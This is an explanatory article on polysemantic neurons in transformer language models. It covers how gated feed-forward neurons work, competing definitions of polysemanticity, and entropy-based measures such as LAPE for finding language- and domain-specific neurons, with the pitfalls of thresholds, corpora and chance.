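# Polysemantic neurons in language models: how they are defined and measured, and how far a single neuron can be interpreted

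## What a neuron in a language model is, and what makes one polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The distinction matters in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by studying its internal parts. Researchers can interpret a neuron directly if it has a short, accurate description, but if most neurons lack one, they first have to find some other unit to study.

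From about 2020 to 2025, the common view was that most neurons in language models are too mixed to interpret one by one. Several groups disputed this in 2026. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "polysemantic" means, which is hard to define without knowing what a neuron does.

### Inside a feed-forward block

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for each token. Each layer changes this vector only by adding to it, so the vector after any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the model's components have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running vector is called the residual stream.

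Each layer has two parts. The attention heads mostly move information between tokens. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. For one token, the block works like this:

1. It takes the token's residual stream vector and rescales it. Call the result x.
2. Each neuron has a fixed reading vector r, and computes the dot product r · x. This number is large when x points the same way as r, close to zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when x points the opposite way.
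3. Each neuron puts that number through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation.
4. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a second fixed vector, its output vector w, and the block adds all these products to the residual stream.

For a plain neuron the activation is

a = σ(r · x + b)

where σ is the nonlinear function and b is a constant, and the neuron adds a × w to the stream. Training sets r, b and w, and they stay the same afterwards, so only a varies from one token to the next. A neuron can push the stream a long way along w or hardly at all, but it cannot push in some other direction when the topic changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron for this reason as a "context-gated steering vector".

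The original transformer used a function called ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Later models switched to smooth approximations of it, such as GELU and Swish. The formula for Swish is

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive z this is almost equal to z, and for large negative z it is almost zero. In between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28, so a plain neuron can be strongly positive but never strongly negative.

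The block usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 neurons in all. Some newer models divide each layer's neurons into groups called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and the neurons in the other experts add nothing.

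### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many recent models, including Llama, use a gated neuron instead of the plain one. The most common type is SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it one neuron at a time. The neuron has two reading vectors, a gate vector g and an input vector r, and its activation is

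a = Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

As before, the neuron adds a × w to the stream. The gate factor, Swish(g · x), is either large and positive or close to zero, just as in a plain neuron. The input factor, r · x, goes through no such function and can be as negative as it likes. When the gate is open and the input factor is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative too, and the neuron subtracts w from the stream. Some made-up numbers show the sizes involved:

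| g · x | r · x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +4 | +11.4 | adds a lot of w |
| +3 | −4 | −11.4 | subtracts a lot of w |
| −3 | +4 | −0.57 | subtracts a little of w |
| −3 | −4 | +0.57 | adds a little of w |

A gated neuron can therefore either add w or subtract it, and many researchers now treat these as two separate units, the neuron's positive and negative poles. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both r and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out. But counting poles instead of whole neurons can change what counts as polysemantic. A neuron that adds w on legal text and subtracts it on recipes is one polysemantic neuron when counted whole, but two monosemantic units when counted by poles. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire,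 counts poles, so its percentages are not directly comparable with older ones for whole neurons.

Even a single pole can be a mixture. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of the two factors. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector close to the direction for the word "again", while its two reading vectors both point roughly the opposite way. Its activations were negative 67.7% of the time, with an open gate and a negative input factor. Gerstner and Schütze had expected mostly positive activations, because similar reading vectors should usually give the two factors the same sign. In the strongest of these negative cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Perhaps the neuron makes "again" less likely where another adverb is due,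 though Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious connection.

The cases that plainly concern "again", such as the word "once" just before it, occurred where both factors were negative. These made up 17.34% of the total, and their activation is positive only because the two negative factors are multiplied. Where both factors were positive, Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern. The neuron's positive activations therefore include both its clearest behaviour and its most obscure, and a list of its highest activations would have shown only the obscure behaviour.

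### Three definitions of "polysemantic"

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard example from a language model. In a very small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a phrase that covers only these four. An older example, from an image model, is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In contrast, the ideal monosemantic neuron that Barez and colleagues describe has a large activation on the word "blue" and an activation close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue.

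Bricken and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to "mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". To check this, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. According to Gerstner and Schütze, such studies may be the most common kind of research on neurons. They are easy to run and don't require a theory of what the rest of the network does, but they leave out everything that happens after the neuron fires.

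Polysemanticity can also be defined by the neuron's role in the computation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later neurons use its output, and they treat similarity between the activating texts as secondary. On this definition, a neuron is polysemantic if it takes part in unrelated computations. Two texts with nothing visible in common may involve the same computation, in which case they alone don't make the neuron polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues still find some neurons polysemantic in this sense.

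Polysemanticity can also be defined by a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once when it fires. They report that this happens in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in the next. Its output vector w never changes, but it can point partly towards several concepts, and which of them makes a difference may depend on the text.

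The same neuron can be polysemantic under one of these definitions and monosemantic under another. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It works through its negative pole, so it adds −w. The neuron looks polysemantic by input, because hacking tools and scripture are unrelated and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John. It is monosemantic by output, since it contributes "John" in both prompts. Its role is less clear from these facts. If one set of earlier neurons activates it for software and a separate set activates it for the Bible, it arguably has two roles that share an output.

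Cammarata describes a similar case, a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic and also seemed to respond to some unrelated text. Many of these seemingly unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat". The tool that had classified them as unrelated used only the text leading up to each activation, so its input left out the word that connected them.

The definitions sometimes agree. Bricken and colleagues describe a second neuron in their small model that responds to a mixture of languages other than English and makes both Russian and Korean tokens more likely, so its inputs and its effects on the output are both mixed.

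Barez and colleagues combine two of the tests. They call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. This is stricter than the input definition alone, because it excludes a neuron that fires on Korean text and on citations but affects the model's behaviour only on Korean. For the same list of concepts, the combined definition therefore never gives a higher count of polysemantic neurons than the input definition.

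### What counts as one concept

Every definition above requires someone to decide when two things are the same concept, because the network does not come with a list of concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on sports cars, vans and taxis. It is monosemantic if the list has a single entry for "car" but polysemantic if the list has separate entries for kinds of car, though the neuron itself is the same. Cammarata reports that this choice also interacts with the size of the network. In the image models he trained, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions several neurons for specific cars replaced it. With a fine-grained list, the small network would look more polysemantic even if none of its neurons responded to unrelated things.

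The mixed-language neuron raises the same difficulty. A researcher could reasonably describe its inputs as many different languages or as a single category, non-English text.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that can be recognised across different contexts. They add that people need not have a name for it, which makes it even harder to say how many concepts a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron might fire inside brackets, inside quotation marks and between two HTML tags. Someone reading the passages might list three concepts, while someone who knew that the model has to keep track of what it has opened and not yet closed would list one. Tigges and colleagues make the general point that responses that seem unrelated at first may share a regularity that becomes apparent only with a better understanding of the computation. But a sufficiently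 clever researcher can find a regularity in almost any set of passages, so a proposed one should predict something, such as new text on which the neuron will fire.

Defining polysemanticity by a neuron's roles or outputs instead of its inputs still requires someone to choose what counts as a single role or concept. For roles, they have to decide how similar two pieces of computation must be to count as the same one. For outputs, "John" is one concept if the concept is the name, but the apostle and the password cracker are two concepts if it is what the name refers to.

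Researchers must also choose how weak an activation can be and still count as firing. Cammarata's Titanic neuron activates more weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so a low cut-off makes it look broader. Cammarata says his estimates depend on such thresholds and on what one views as one thing, and he thinks it matters more why certain things share a neuron than how many neurons pass a test. That is reasonable, but a percentage of monosemantic neurons is hard to interpret without the rule that produced it.

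### Superposition, ambiguous words and other uses of "neuron"

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. This can work when few concepts are present at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference. Superposition among a layer's neurons implies that some are polysemantic, because a layer with more concepts than neurons must use some neurons for more than one concept.

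A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and two concepts, and the first concept sets the activations to (1, 1) while the second sets them to (1, −1). These directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than neurons, so there is no superposition, but the first neuron is equally active for both concepts. (The second neuron has one concept on each pole, so it would count as monosemantic if each pole is counted separately.) Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

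Superposition may also occur in only some parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the feed-forward neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference.

Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders mainly because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items, usually called features, from a long learned list. Bricken and colleagues, for example, rewrote the activations of 512 neurons using 4,096 features.

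A polysemantic neuron also differs from a word with several senses, because what makes a neuron polysemantic is the number of concepts it responds to, not the number of words. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, so a neuron that fires on "bank" in both senses responds to two concepts. A neuron that fires on "bank", "lender" and "credit union", but not on "bank" in the river sense, responds to only one. A method that compares only the words in the activating passages will misclassify both neurons.

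Finally, some studies use "neuron" for a dimension of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means one of the 4,096 numbers in the running vector rather than one of the 14,336 units in a feed-forward block. One reason to expect different results for the two is that the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role in the computation. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has nothing comparable. Leaving aside some details of the rescaling step, one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every vector that reads from it or adds to it in the same way, without changing the model's predictions. Each dimension would then respond to a different mixture of concepts. A high share of polysemantic dimensions in the residual stream is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about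 the neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

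## Measuring a neuron by the entropy of its activity across kinds of text

Working out by hand what a neuron responds to is slow, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Researchers therefore often begin by automatically computing how evenly each neuron's activity spreads over different kinds of text. This measure, called context entropy, is low for a neuron that fires almost only on Japanese and high for one that fires equally on all kinds of text. Researchers mostly use it to find neurons that specialise in a language or a subject. It does not show whether a neuron is monosemantic, because a specialised neuron can still be polysemantic and a monosemantic neuron can fire on every kind of text.

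### From firing rates to entropy

The calculation needs a corpus sorted into K kinds of text, or contexts, such as languages or subjects. For each neuron, it has three steps:

1. Run the model over the texts in each context k and record the neuron's rate r_k, which is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Some researchers record its average activation instead.
2. Divide each rate by the sum of all K rates. This gives the neuron's shares, p_k = r_k / (r_1 + … + r_K), which add up to 1.
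3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

A share of zero adds nothing to the sum. With base-2 logarithms, H is measured in bits. H is zero if all the activity falls in one context, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, if every context has the same share. The quantity 2^H is the effective number of contexts. For a neuron that is equally active in three contexts and silent elsewhere, it is 3.

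Suppose the corpus has four contexts: law, code, cooking and medicine. The maximum is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Law | Code | Cooking | Medicine | Entropy (bits) | Effective contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contractual duties | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| B: court rulings and oven temperatures | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
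| C: commas | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| D: database queries and colour codes | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

For neuron A, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.02 bits. The three smaller shares contribute 0.76 bits of this, so the effective number of contexts is about 2 even though 80% of the neuron's activity is in law.

Neurons A and B have almost the same entropy, but A has one meaning and B has two unrelated ones. The comma neuron has the highest possible entropy but only one meaning. Neuron D has the lowest possible entropy but two unrelated meanings, both of which happen to occur only in code. Ranking these neurons from lowest to highest entropy would therefore put a polysemantic neuron first and a monosemantic one last.

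Context entropy therefore measures how much a neuron specialises in particular contexts. It is related to polysemanticity because unrelated meanings often appear in different kinds of text, which raises the entropy. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, which responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, would have an entropy of 2 bits if those four were the contexts and it fired equally on each. But the comma neuron also has an entropy of 2 bits, so telling the two apart would require reading the texts themselves.

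There is some evidence that specialised units are easier to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) computed the same entropy for the features of sparse autoencoders. They had one language model describe each feature and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. The predictions tended to be better for features with lower entropy, though the correlation was moderate. The entropy reveals little about a feature's content. For example, one of their English features was described as responding to conversational fragments and filler words, and another to the numbers, dates and conjunctions of formal writing.

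(The "entropy neurons" in a model's last layer are something different, and take their name from their effect on how uncertain the model's predictions are.)

### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most widely used version, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). The contexts are languages, and a neuron counts as firing whenever the output of its nonlinear function is above zero. In a gated neuron this means the gate factor alone, so the three steps become:

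r_k = P(Swish(g · x) > 0 | language k)

p_k = r_k / Σ r_j

LAPE = −Σ p_k log p_k

Tang and colleagues estimated the rates from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages. They kept the neurons with the lowest 1% of LAPE scores, and counted a neuron in this group as specific to a language if its rate there was above the 95th percentile of all the rates. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they studied, this threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in a language to qualify. One neuron can qualify for several languages.

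To check that these neurons matter, Tang and colleagues set them to zero, one language at a time. In LLaMA-2 7B this mainly worsened the model's predictions in the language concerned. For the 70B model they also had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. These are the ratings for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers | Japanese answers |
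|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Removing a language's own neurons harms the model's answers in that language more than removing another language's neurons does, and removing random neurons makes little difference. But removing the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as removing the French neurons did. When Tang and colleagues instead raised the activity of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

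These results are from models released in 2022 and 2023, and later tests have been less favourable. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) repeated the ablation on LLaMA-2 7B with multiple-choice tests and found almost no effect. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons raised accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 38.3%. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy on a Chinese test from 34.7% to 34.1%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 31.7%. Guessing gives about 25% on these tests, which left little room for the scores to fall. The neurons may also matter more for writing in a language, which is harder than picking an answer in it.

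*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small but selective effect on the same kind of test. When the researchers replaced the activations of a language's LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages on other languages, reading comprehension fell by 2.75 percentage points in that language and by 0.07 points in the others. LAPE seems to find some neurons that contribute to a language, but a low LAPE score doesn't show that the model depends on a neuron, so each set of neurons needs its own ablation test.

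### Why the 1% is not a finding

Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the roughly 2.29 million in LLaMA-2 70B. This is 1% of the total because they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Other researchers applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B and got 4,587 neurons, which is 1% of that model's 458,752, rounded down. The method would select just as many neurons in a model where none had any real preference for a language, because some neurons always have the lowest scores. These counts are therefore not evidence that about 1% of neurons specialise in languages.

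Other studies use different cut-offs. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, use the lowest 5% because they want neurons to fine-tune. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 1% for every method it compares, so that each selects the same number of neurons. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) looks at scores beyond the lowest 1%.

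Useful neurons also don't seem to be limited to the 1% with the lowest entropy. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer questions in a different language from the one they were asked in, by switching off one language's neurons and boosting another's. This worked 42.3% of the time with the lowest 1% of neurons. The success rate rose with each larger selection, reaching 55.4% with the lowest 5%, although the gains were shrinking by then.

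Estimating how many neurons specialise requires a rule that doesn't fix the answer in advance, such as a cut-off on the share of a neuron's activity that occurs in one kind of text. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) counted the neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one of four contexts: English, Spanish, Chinese and code. It found 1.14% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.65% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.84% in Mistral-7B. The 60% cut-off is also a choice, and a lower one would give a higher count, but the count could still have come out at zero or 30%, so its closeness to 1% is a coincidence.

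### Domains and programming languages

The formula also works with categories other than languages. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that take both images and text, using five domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving and satellite images. It again selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the language-model part of LLaVA-NeXT, 2,120 neurons were specific to satellite images and 423 to documents. Manipulating the domain-specific neurons changed the models' accuracy by at most 10%. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses single words as the categories, which gives a finer measure.

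Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to eleven programming languages and English. They warn that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. The usual settings also select different numbers of neurons for different languages, which makes the effects of ablation hard to compare, so they selected about 400 neurons for each language. For some programming languages, such as C# and Java, they could not find neurons that could be removed without harming performance on the other programming languages.

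One would expect this if the model has neurons for constructions that many programming languages share. A neuron that fires equally often on curly brackets in C, C++, C#, Java and JavaScript has one meaning, but its entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and it would not count as a Java neuron.

### Language or script

A neuron that fires mostly on Hindi could be responding to the language or to the letters. To tell which, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same. They then ran LAPE on the original text and on the converted text. If the neurons responded to the language itself, LAPE should have selected roughly the same ones both times.

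The entropy measure mostly selected different neurons for the original and converted text. Verma and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of neurons as the number in both divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between original and converted text was typically below 0.3. The overlap between converted text and English was close to zero, so the converted text wasn't activating English neurons instead.

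In another experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, and LAPE's selection changed much less. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. The low overlap is therefore unlikely to mean that LAPE picks different neurons every time the text changes. A failure to understand the converted text isn't the explanation either, because they found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which can translate that text reasonably well.

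Other results fit this finding. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and suggested that shared characters were the reason. Gurgurov and colleagues studied 21 languages in 2025 and found that those in non-Latin scripts had more language-specific neurons (1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese) and shared few of them with Latin-script languages.

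Script may still not fully describe what these neurons respond to. Verma and colleagues converted Hindi into Latin letters in two ways, one with accents and one without, and the two versions also activated largely separate sets of neurons. The neurons may be responding to familiar sequences of tokens, which change with the spelling. These neurons also affect which language the model writes. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons that LAPE selected only for Hindi in its own script to their average values on English text, Llama-3.2-1B began to write fluent English.

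A neuron's low entropy can depend on which languages the corpus includes. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use the Devanagari script. If Hindi is the only one of them in the corpus, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters has an entropy of zero and looks like a Hindi neuron. Adding Marathi and Nepali text raises its entropy to 1.58 bits, if it is equally active on all three languages, and makes it look less specialised. The neuron responds to the script in both cases, but neither entropy value shows this.

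### Rare neurons and chance

Dividing the rates by their sum removes information about how often the neuron fires overall. Suppose a neuron is equally likely to fire in each of four equally large contexts but fires only five times in the corpus. The chance that all five firings land in the same context is 4 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.4%. Among 459,000 such neurons, about 1,800 would have an entropy of zero by chance. More generally, with K contexts and N independent firings, the measured entropy is too low by roughly (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits on average. For four contexts, this is 0.11 bits with 20 firings and 0.001 bits with 2,000.

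The problem is worse in practice, because firings aren't independent. All five might come from one document that keeps repeating the same name.

LAPE therefore uses a threshold, which Gurgurov and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper discards inactive neurons whose entropy is trivially low. But it also discards neurons that are rare and specialised. A neuron that fires on 1% of French tokens, such as those in one verb ending, and never on any other language is completely specific to French, yet it falls far below the threshold. So LAPE finds neurons that fire on a large part of all text in a language. Andrylie and colleagues deal with repetition more directly by requiring a feature to be active in at least 98% of a language's example texts, so that no single document can account for the result, but this also rules out rare features.

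Researchers can instead keep the rare neurons and estimate the entropies that chance would produce. They shuffle only the context labels among the documents and recompute every neuron's entropy. Repeating this many times gives the range of entropies expected for each neuron if the labels were unrelated to its activity. A real entropy well below that range is evidence that the neuron fires preferentially in some contexts. The shuffle should reassign labels to whole documents, not single tokens, so that all the firings in a document stay together. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses shuffled labels in a similar way to check probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Both controls keep the proportions of the labels but break their connection to the text.

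A chi-squared test is quicker. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which the researcher counts how often a neuron is active in each of four grammatical categories, compares the counts with those expected from the categories' sizes, and keeps only neurons for which the difference is significant. At a significance level of 0.05, about 23,000 of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would pass by chance, so a researcher testing a whole model needs a stricter level. In a very large corpus, even tiny preferences become significant, so the entropy is still useful as a measure of how strong a preference is.

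### Negative activations

LAPE counts a neuron as inactive whenever its activation is at or below zero. A gate factor can be slightly negative on one language and almost exactly zero on another, and LAPE does not distinguish between these cases.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds that the difference matters, especially for English. The researchers selected neurons by comparing the whole distribution of gate values between languages, including negative values. Of the English neurons they found, 63–72% had a negative average gate value on English text. They then tried to switch the model's output from English to other languages by resetting English neurons. The output was in the intended language 75% of the time when they reset the neurons with negative averages, 15% when they reset those with positive averages, and 1% when they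 reset LAPE's English neurons.

This casts doubt on Tang and colleagues' explanation for finding only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. They speculated that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer special neurons for it. There may instead be more English neurons that a rule based only on positive values can't detect.

Using the neuron's full activation instead of the gate factor alone made LAPE much worse at selecting neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The input factor is negative about as often as it is positive, so the full activation is above zero on about 50% of tokens in every language. The shares are therefore nearly equal, and the entropy is close to its maximum for almost every neuron. Replacing the activations of neurons selected by gate values damaged their own language 22.8 times as much as other languages, compared with only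 4.5 times for neurons selected by full activation.

The cut-off at zero is a problem here. Counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately would give each pole its own entropy. Armstrong and colleagues instead average the absolute value of the full activation, so a strong negative activation counts as much as a strong positive one. This loses the distinction between the poles, so a neuron that adds w on Spanish text and subtracts it on Chinese text would look active on both.

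### Unequal corpora

Using counts of firings instead of rates would make the entropy depend on the sizes of the corpora. If the law corpus had ten times as many tokens as each of the other three, the comma neuron from the table would have 10/13 of its firings in law and 1/13 in each of the others. Its entropy would be 1.15 bits instead of 2, and it would look almost as specialised as neuron A. Using rates removes this effect. Many researchers also make the corpora about equal in size so that the rates are equally precise, as Huo and colleagues did with around 20 million tokens per domain.

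The corpora can also differ in ways that adjusting for size won't fix. Armstrong and colleagues took their English from Wikipedia articles, their code from short programming exercises, and their Spanish and Chinese from a dataset of translations. A neuron that is more active on their English text might be responding to encyclopedic writing rather than to English. The best remedy is to use the same sentences in every language, as Verma and colleagues did. This isn't possible when the contexts are subjects rather than languages, because a legal text and a recipe can't have the same content.

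Routing also complicates this measure in mixture-of-experts models, because a neuron can fire only on tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the router sends code to one expert more often than it sends other text, every neuron in that expert will look somewhat specialised in code. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this by dividing each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received. The neurons' domain preferences persisted in all six models they tested.

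### The choice of contexts

Armstrong and colleagues repeated their count of specialised neurons in the same models, using four school subjects as the contexts: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. This time, none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject. The 99th percentile of a neuron's largest share of activity in any one subject was at most 38.8%, compared with 25% for a neuron with no preference.

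Ablation gave a similar contrast. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for a language or for code raised the model's prediction error on that kind of text by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats per token, and hardly affected other kinds. (A one-nat rise typically means the model gives the correct token a probability 2.7 times smaller.) Ablating the neurons most selective for a subject did much less selective damage, though it was still up to 2.4 times as large in the target subject as elsewhere.

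Armstrong and colleagues conclude that specialised groups of neurons form only where kinds of text in the training data use mostly different tokens, as Spanish and Chinese do. Biology and physics questions share most of their tokens. This conclusion is plausible and fits the finding on script, but the result of zero for subjects is weaker evidence than it may appear, for two reasons.

The subjects overlap because the "elementary science" questions include biology. Even a neuron that responded only to photosynthesis would split its activity between elementary science and biomedicine, and could miss the 60% mark.

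Averaging absolute activations also hides the selectivity of neurons that fire rarely. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.05 on nearly all text but 2 on 1% of the tokens in biomedical questions. Its average is 0.0695 on biomedicine and 0.05 on each of the other three subjects. Its biomedical share is only 32%, and its entropy is 1.98 bits of a possible 2. Counting only activations above 1 as firing would give the same neuron a biomedical share of 100% and an entropy of zero.

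Zhou and colleagues found clearer differences between domains with another method. For each of nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they ranked the neurons in each layer by the size of their contributions to the residual stream and took the top 6.25%. They did this twice for each group, on separate documents. The two sets for the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons, while sets for different groups shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%, so the differences between domains are too consistent to be chance.

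These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues. A neuron can be among the most active on medical text, and so help distinguish it from other text, even if most of its activity is on other kinds of text. The two studies also used different models and domains, and Zhou and colleagues' groups include Chinese and code, where Armstrong and colleagues also found specialisation.

Zhou and colleagues also compared texts with similar content in different formats. The neurons they selected using multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% on average with those they selected using open-ended tasks, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. A researcher who took legal text from exam questions and cooking text from recipe blogs would therefore find many "law" neurons that respond to exam questions.

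## Finer entropy measures: single words, word similarity and levels of activation

A neuron that looks unspecialised across school subjects may still respond to only a handful of words. Context entropy also reduces a neuron's activity in each context to a single number, such as its firing rate. Researchers have tried to remove these limitations by using single tokens as the contexts and by comparing a neuron's full spread of activations on different kinds of text. These measures detect some things that context entropy misses, but they too can score a polysemantic unit well and a monosemantic unit poorly.

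Most of the language-model results come from dimensions of the residual stream, so they are weak evidence about feed-forward neurons.

### Token entropy

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, in *TopK Language Models*, treat every token in the vocabulary as a context of its own. If the corpus has N tokens and h(i) is a unit's activation on the i-th of them, the calculation for each vocabulary token d is

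μ_d = (1/N) Σ h(i), summed over the positions i where d occurs

p_d = μ_d / Σ μ_j

token entropy = −Σ p_d log p_d

A low value means that a few tokens account for most of the unit's activity.

Takahashi and colleagues used this to compare a standard transformer with a design of their own, the TopK model. In every layer except the last two, a TopK model keeps only the 64 largest numbers in each token's residual stream vector and sets the rest to zero. This builds the sparsity of a sparse autoencoder into the model itself. They trained both kinds of model on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. These are the average entropies for the 24-layer models, including the semantic entropy explained below:

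| | Standard model | TopK models |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, early layers | 9.3–9.5 | 6–7 |
| Token entropy, middle layers | falls sharply in layers 5–7, then slowly rises | 6–7 |
| Token entropy, near the output | 8–9 | 6–7, then a sharp rise in the last two layers |
| Semantic entropy | 4.3–4.4 in all layers | 3.0–3.7, then a sharp rise in the last two layers |

The TopK model with 2,048 dimensions had lower entropies than the one with 1,024. The dimensions in the middle layers of the standard model differed a lot from one another. The same contrast between the two designs appeared in models with 8 and 16 layers.

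Takahashi and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm for token entropy. If the logarithm is natural, an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to about 12,000 equally weighted tokens and 6.5 to about 670. With base 2, the numbers are about 680 and 90. Either way, the typical dimension in a TopK model is active on many different tokens.

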